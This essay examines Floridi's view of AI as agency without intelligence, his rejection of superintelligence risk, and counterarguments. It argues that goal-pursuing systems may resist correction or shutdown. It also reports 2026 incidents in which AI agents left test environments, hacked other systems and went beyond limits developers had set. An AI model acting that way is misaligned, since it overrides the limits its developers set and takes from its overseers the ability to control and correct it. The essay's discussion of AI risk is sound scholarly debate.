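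In *Esto no es inteligencia*, the book's Spanish edition, Floridi (2026) predicts that people will soon use "AI" as they use "HP" for horsepower, without expecting an engine to have hooves or a mane. He thinks creating agency without intelligence is as momentous as creating intelligent beings would have been, but different in nature and consequences. In *La differenza fondamentale by Luciano Floridi*, Montanucci (2026) reports that Floridi counts AI systems as agents by the three criteria but holds that their agency lacks intentionality, consciousness and "the capacity for self-determined purposes".

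Floridi therefore agrees with Shea that AI systems do not set their own purposes, but he doesn't think an agent has to. Multiple realisability, the idea that agency can exist in many materials, helps him against anyone who reserves agency for living things. It does not answer the octopus objection, because Figà-Talamanca denies that the arm is an agent even though it is living tissue. Nor does it show that Floridi's three criteria are enough for agency.

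The reply also raises a problem for the other half of Floridi's thesis, that AI systems lack intelligence. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), defends multiple realisability by arguing that it would be implausible to deny agency to an AI system that behaved and functioned exactly like a human. The same reasoning applies to intelligence, so if Floridi accepts it for agency, he has to explain why intelligence should be different.

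One could also define "AI" in a way that leaves open whether AI systems are agents. The speaker in PhilTech Talks' *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency* recommends this, noting that Floridi and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both define AI in terms of agency. One could then consider whether each system is an agent separately.

### A thermostat, a chatbot and a coding agent

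Whether a system counts as an agent depends heavily on the test, as three examples show. They are an ordinary thermostat, a chatbot without tools answering a single question, and a 2026 coding agent, which is a language model that can use tools to read files and to write, run and correct code for hours at a time. Floridi's criteria give these results when applied to what a user sees while each system is working.

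| System | Responds to stimuli | Changes state unprompted | Changes its own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | no | no |
| Chatbot | yes | no | no |
| Coding agent | yes | yes, once it has a task | yes, as it revises its approach |

The chatbot doesn't count as an agent for the same reason that the matchbox machine Menace doesn't when someone watches only one game, which is that the observer doesn't see it learn. Floridi calls ChatGPT an agent because he includes the training that improved it. At that level of abstraction, the chatbot and the coding agent both count as agents, and the criteria don't distinguish between them.

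Other accounts treat agency as a matter of degree. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, for instance, write of AI systems exercising "some degree of agency", by which they mean a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. Dung goes further and separates five dimensions, so that one system can rank higher than another on some and lower on others:

- A system is goal-directed if it seeks or maintains certain states across many situations, so that ascribing goals to it helps to predict what it does.
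- It is autonomous to the extent that it functions without someone deliberately setting it going, and more so if it relies on what it has learned.
- It has direct impact (Dung's term is "efficacy") if it changes its surroundings without a person carrying out the change.
- It plans if it has learned that some steps are worth taking only for what they make possible later.
- It acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

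Dung himself judged that plain chatbots lack autonomy and direct impact. The other entries below apply his definitions.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | minimal at most | minimal | clear, since it persists after failures |
| Autonomy | minimal, with no learning | none, since it waits for a prompt | partial, since it needs a task but then continues alone |
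| Direct impact | yes, on the heating | none, only text | yes, on files and programs |
| Planning | none | short | long |
| Acting for reasons | no | disputed | disputed |

The thermostat ranks above the chatbot on two dimensions, although the chatbot is far more sophisticated. A thermostat switches on the heating itself without being asked, whereas a chatbot's advice changes nothing until somebody follows it. Floridi's criteria don't show this because his "autonomy" concerns external stimuli, while Dung's concerns human intervention.

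The second scale also shows what changes when developers turn a chatbot into a coding agent. The language model may stay the same, but tools give the system direct impact, and memory and repeated attempts let it pursue one goal through many steps. These differences matter for deciding how closely to supervise a system, and Dung suggests they may also help explain when an AI system would seek power.

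The last row remains disputed. A coding agent can write down why it chose a repair and drop that explanation when a test shows it is wrong. This looks like reflecting on reasons, but the written explanation may not be what produced the choice. Dung leaves consciousness out of his definition, so researchers could investigate this question by examining the agent's behaviour and internal representations.

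The five dimensions also make it harder to separate agency from intelligence, as Floridi does. Dung holds that even the simplest forms of planning and acting for reasons require some intelligence, and he expects long-range planning to increase with general intelligence. Floridi can reply that by "intelligence" Dung means a set of abilities, while Floridi means understanding. But intelligence in Dung's sense is still part of what makes a coding agent more of an agent than a thermostat.

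## The ultraintelligent machine and the dispute over AI risk

Floridi concludes from his thesis that AI systems, since they have no intelligence, are not on their way to having more of it than people do, and that anyone who fears a superintelligence is afraid of something nobody knows how to build. He argued this briefly in the *Financial Times* in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016), and at length in the essay *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022).

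The essay's title refers to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People now usually call such a machine a superintelligence and the explosion the Singularity.

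### Two churches

Floridi describes the debate as a quarrel between two faiths. "Singularitarians" believe that an artificial ultraintelligence is likely, or at least possible, in the foreseeable future, that it might dominate humanity, and that people alive today have a duty to prevent it or make it benign. "AItheists" reply that AI is only computers, which only manipulate symbols, so there is no real AI and nothing to worry about.

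Floridi rejects both Singularitarianism and AItheism and places himself in the "boring middle", but he is closer to the AItheists. He agrees with them that machines do not think or know anything. He objects that they keep changing their list of what computers cannot do, and that they miss how much machines can change the world without thinking. Against the Singularitarians, he says that AGI, which he calls "true AI", is logically possible but "utterly implausible". He also criticises experts who say it will not arrive "for a long time", because if that were so, he writes, people should panic immediately.

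Floridi accepts that an ultraintelligence would put humanity in deep trouble, and says the same of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He disagrees with the Singularitarians about whether such a machine is coming, and his essay gives several arguments that it is not.

### Teapots, zeros and turkeys

The philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for any telescope to detect. Nobody could disprove its existence, but that is no reason to believe in it. Floridi thinks the claim that ultraintelligence "could" develop is similar, unlike the claim that an earthquake could happen in Japan. He would reconsider if someone found anything in computer science that made ultraintelligence even remotely plausible. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence of that sort, at least on Good's definition. Mathematics is only one intellectual activity, but it is one of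 the hardest for people.

Some people expect the intelligence of machines to grow slowly from its present level. Floridi answers that machines today are as intelligent as an abacus, which has zero intelligence, and that adding zeros always gives zero. This argument works only if intelligence means understanding. The ability to complete tasks is well above zero and still growing, as Floridi himself emphasises. A machine could therefore outperform people at every intellectual activity without understanding what it is doing, and it would arguably still be ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

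Singularitarians also appeal to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Floridi replies with a joke from *The Economist* about turkeys, whose average weight rose from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30. If that trend continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. Real growth often follows an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then levelling off. That is a good reason to distrust simple projections, but it doesn't show where the curve will flatten. Floridi gives no reason to expect machines to stop at or below the human level, and chess programs kept improving after they passed it.

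He makes a better argument with an analogy he credits to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, that climbing a tree is not the first step towards the moon. A method can keep improving and still be the wrong one. Whether this applies to AI depends on the aim, because more success at tasks may bring AI no closer to understanding, while every success brings it closer to outperforming people.

The essay also uses the Turing test to check whether AI is getting closer. Floridi, who hates aubergine, promised to eat a plateful if a program passed by July 2018. None did, but programs have passed since, so by his own measure AI has come closer.

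### What Floridi fears in 2026

None of this has changed Floridi's mind. In the interview that Instituto Humanitas Unisinos posted in December 2026, he described the theory of an AI apocalypse as a mixture of disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed. In September he had told ISSNAF that enthusiasts and catastrophists are allies, because both assume that AI is an intelligence on its way to surpassing humans. He recalled that when he served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, the group spent its time on bias, accountability and data governance, and had enough to discuss without considering a rogue superintelligence.

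Floridi does think AI is dangerous. In 2016 he warned that people might misuse it "to the detriment of both the species and the planet". Italpress's *IA, Floridi "Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa"* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he recommended a "good fear" of an extremely powerful tool and listed the real worries as who controls what, data and the environmental impact. But he told Fontevecchia that people should adopt AI intelligently and critically and not try to slow it down.

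His list overlaps with that of the people he criticises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which AI might cause human extinction. The first is accident or misuse. In 2022, for example, researchers showed that a system for designing medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. This requires no superintelligence, and Floridi could accept it as an extreme case of the misuse he warns about. The second, which Floridi dismisses, is that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests.

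### Danger without understanding

The main reply to Floridi is that a system does not have to understand anything to be dangerous in this second way. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known writers on the risk, define intelligence by success. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives.
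2. Floridi accepts that AI systems are increasingly successful at tasks, including some that are beyond people. He calls this agency.
3. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat.
4. A system that is good at achieving goals will pursue the goal it actually has, even if nobody wants the result. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running and acquires more resources, so the system may also resist correction.
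5. None of these steps requires the system to understand what it is doing.
6. Denying that AI systems understand therefore does not remove the danger, which grows as they become more effective.

AlphaZero shows why the fifth step is plausible. It can beat its opponents even if it has no idea what a game is.

The first two steps need a qualification. Floridi's three criteria for agency do not mention goals or success, and the matchbox machine Menace was an agent even while it was still losing. Intelligence in Bostrom's and Russell's sense corresponds to the "ability to act successfully" that Floridi says engineers have separated from intelligence. They can agree with him about what the machines do and still use the word "intelligence" differently.

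Good's intelligence explosion does not require understanding either. AlphaZero's self-improvement, which Floridi compares to a pair of knives that can sharpen themselves, is a small version of Good's loop, confined to one game. Whether the same could happen in AI design depends on whether a program can test its designs as reliably as AlphaZero can score a game.

Few published replies name Floridi, and those that do make different arguments. The Next Web's *Just because robots can't enslave us today* (2016) attacked his newspaper article a week after it appeared. It cited the speed of progress and the number of prominent technologists who were worried, and objected that Floridi had inferred too much from one program's silly answer in a Turing test competition. It was right that one program's failure was weak evidence about later programs. But the danger it described was a "self-conscious machine",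 so it shared Floridi's assumption that a dangerous machine would need a mind.

*Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (Simeone 2022) compares the stories that Floridi and Bostrom tell. Bostrom's is about sudden, spectacular violence. Floridi draws attention to what the environmental writer Rob Nixon calls "slow violence", harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, such as bias in a search engine's suggestions. Simeone warns that Floridi's approach could push preventive safety work aside, and that Bostrom's could lead people to overlook those who are suffering now. She does not dispute that AI is agency without intelligence. Sven Nyholm, speaking at PhilTech Talks, comes nearest to the main reply by comparing Russell's definition of AI with Floridi's. He thinks the two views can be combined, but he is discussing agency, not risk.

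### Floridi's possible answers

Floridi could answer that machines succeed only where people have enveloped the environment for them. A machine that depends on such an envelope cannot simply start working outside it and take over.

Events in 2026 count against relying on the envelope for protection. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. Floridi could fairly say that the agents only moved from one digital environment to another, and that they would have achieved nothing in a place not adapted to them, such as a muddy field. But his 2022 essay also says that people have filled the world with devices, sensors and data until it suits such machines. The envelope therefore gives less protection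 as people extend it to more of the world.

A second possible answer is that AI systems have no purposes of their own, as Shea also argues. This rules out the resentful or ambitious robots of films, but Bostrom does not rely on them and has complained about "those inane Terminator pictures". Midas was harmed by his own wish because he specified it badly, and an AI system can likewise get a harmful goal from the people who build or use it.

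Floridi might add that a system with no purposes has no reason to resist being switched off. The fourth premise supplies a reason, because a system that is off cannot finish its task. Experiments are needed to find out how often real systems act on that reason. The incidents of 2026 show agents going beyond limits that developers had set, but not refusing to be switched off.

Floridi most often answers that people are at fault. He told ISSNAF that a system without understanding cannot answer for what it does, so responsibility stays with those who designed, bought and deployed it. The Commission's plan to investigate the companies fits this view. Applying the principle may be harder, because some lawyers think a research exemption means the law does not cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

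However, knowing who is to blame does not make an accident less likely. Swoboda and colleagues examine a general version of this answer, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity only through human failings, so society should work on those failings and has little need to study superintelligence. They agree that this would reduce many serious risks, but point out that researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous between them. If a defender counts their lack of coordination as a failing too, every harm from technology becomes a human failing by definition, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Finding out which failings matter most may also require studying the scenarios that Floridi dismisses.

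If people are the problem, they can decide not to build a dangerous system. Steven Pinker has recommended this for a "Doomsday Computer". Swoboda and colleagues see the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development as an application of the same idea. Floridi wants people to take responsibility for AI, but by opposing attempts to slow its development, he rejects one of the main ways they could do so.

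Floridi could give a better answer by questioning how far the success of AI will extend. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". From this, Swoboda and colleagues infer that it could manipulate markets and public opinion and find resources without human help. But a definition does not show that such a machine is possible. The proofs of 2026 came in a field where a computer can check every step, and no comparable check exists for politics or persuasion. Floridi could accept that an effective system with the wrong goal is dangerous, but doubt that any system will be effective enough, in enough areas, to escape human control.

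This would be a forecast about what AI systems will be able to do. Floridi would have to keep defending it as they improve, and the claim that they understand nothing would not help him do so.

### Whether the fear distracts from real harms

Floridi's last objection to the fear of superintelligence is moral. He calls the fear "irresponsibly distracting", a worry for people in rich countries who forget what others suffer. He cites a 2019 report by UNICEF and the World Health Organization, which found that 2.2 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water. He also says that climate change, not AI, is humanity's biggest existential threat.

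Others make a similar charge about the harms of AI itself. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". Researchers can test whether talk of doomsday makes people care less about present harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 people from the United States, the second 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 from the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. Participants then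 rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second and third studies also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk. The p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

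| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
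| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people, ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Only the rating of impact in the second study fell, and the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce the drop, and participants in every group of that study thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Writers who take existential risk seriously have welcomed the result, and *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* cites it as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

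That goes too far, because the experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. Floridi also objects to where public attention and effort go. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

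There is less evidence about institutions, but Swoboda and colleagues find little sign of distraction there either. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues still expect some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe, so someone with a limited budget might have to choose between the two goals.

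None of these studies compares spending on AI risk with spending on clean water or the climate, the comparison Floridi made in 2022. Even a clear result from that comparison would not settle whether concern about AI risk is a distraction, because money spent on a real danger is not wasted. The charge of distraction therefore depends on his earlier claim that ultraintelligence is utterly implausible.
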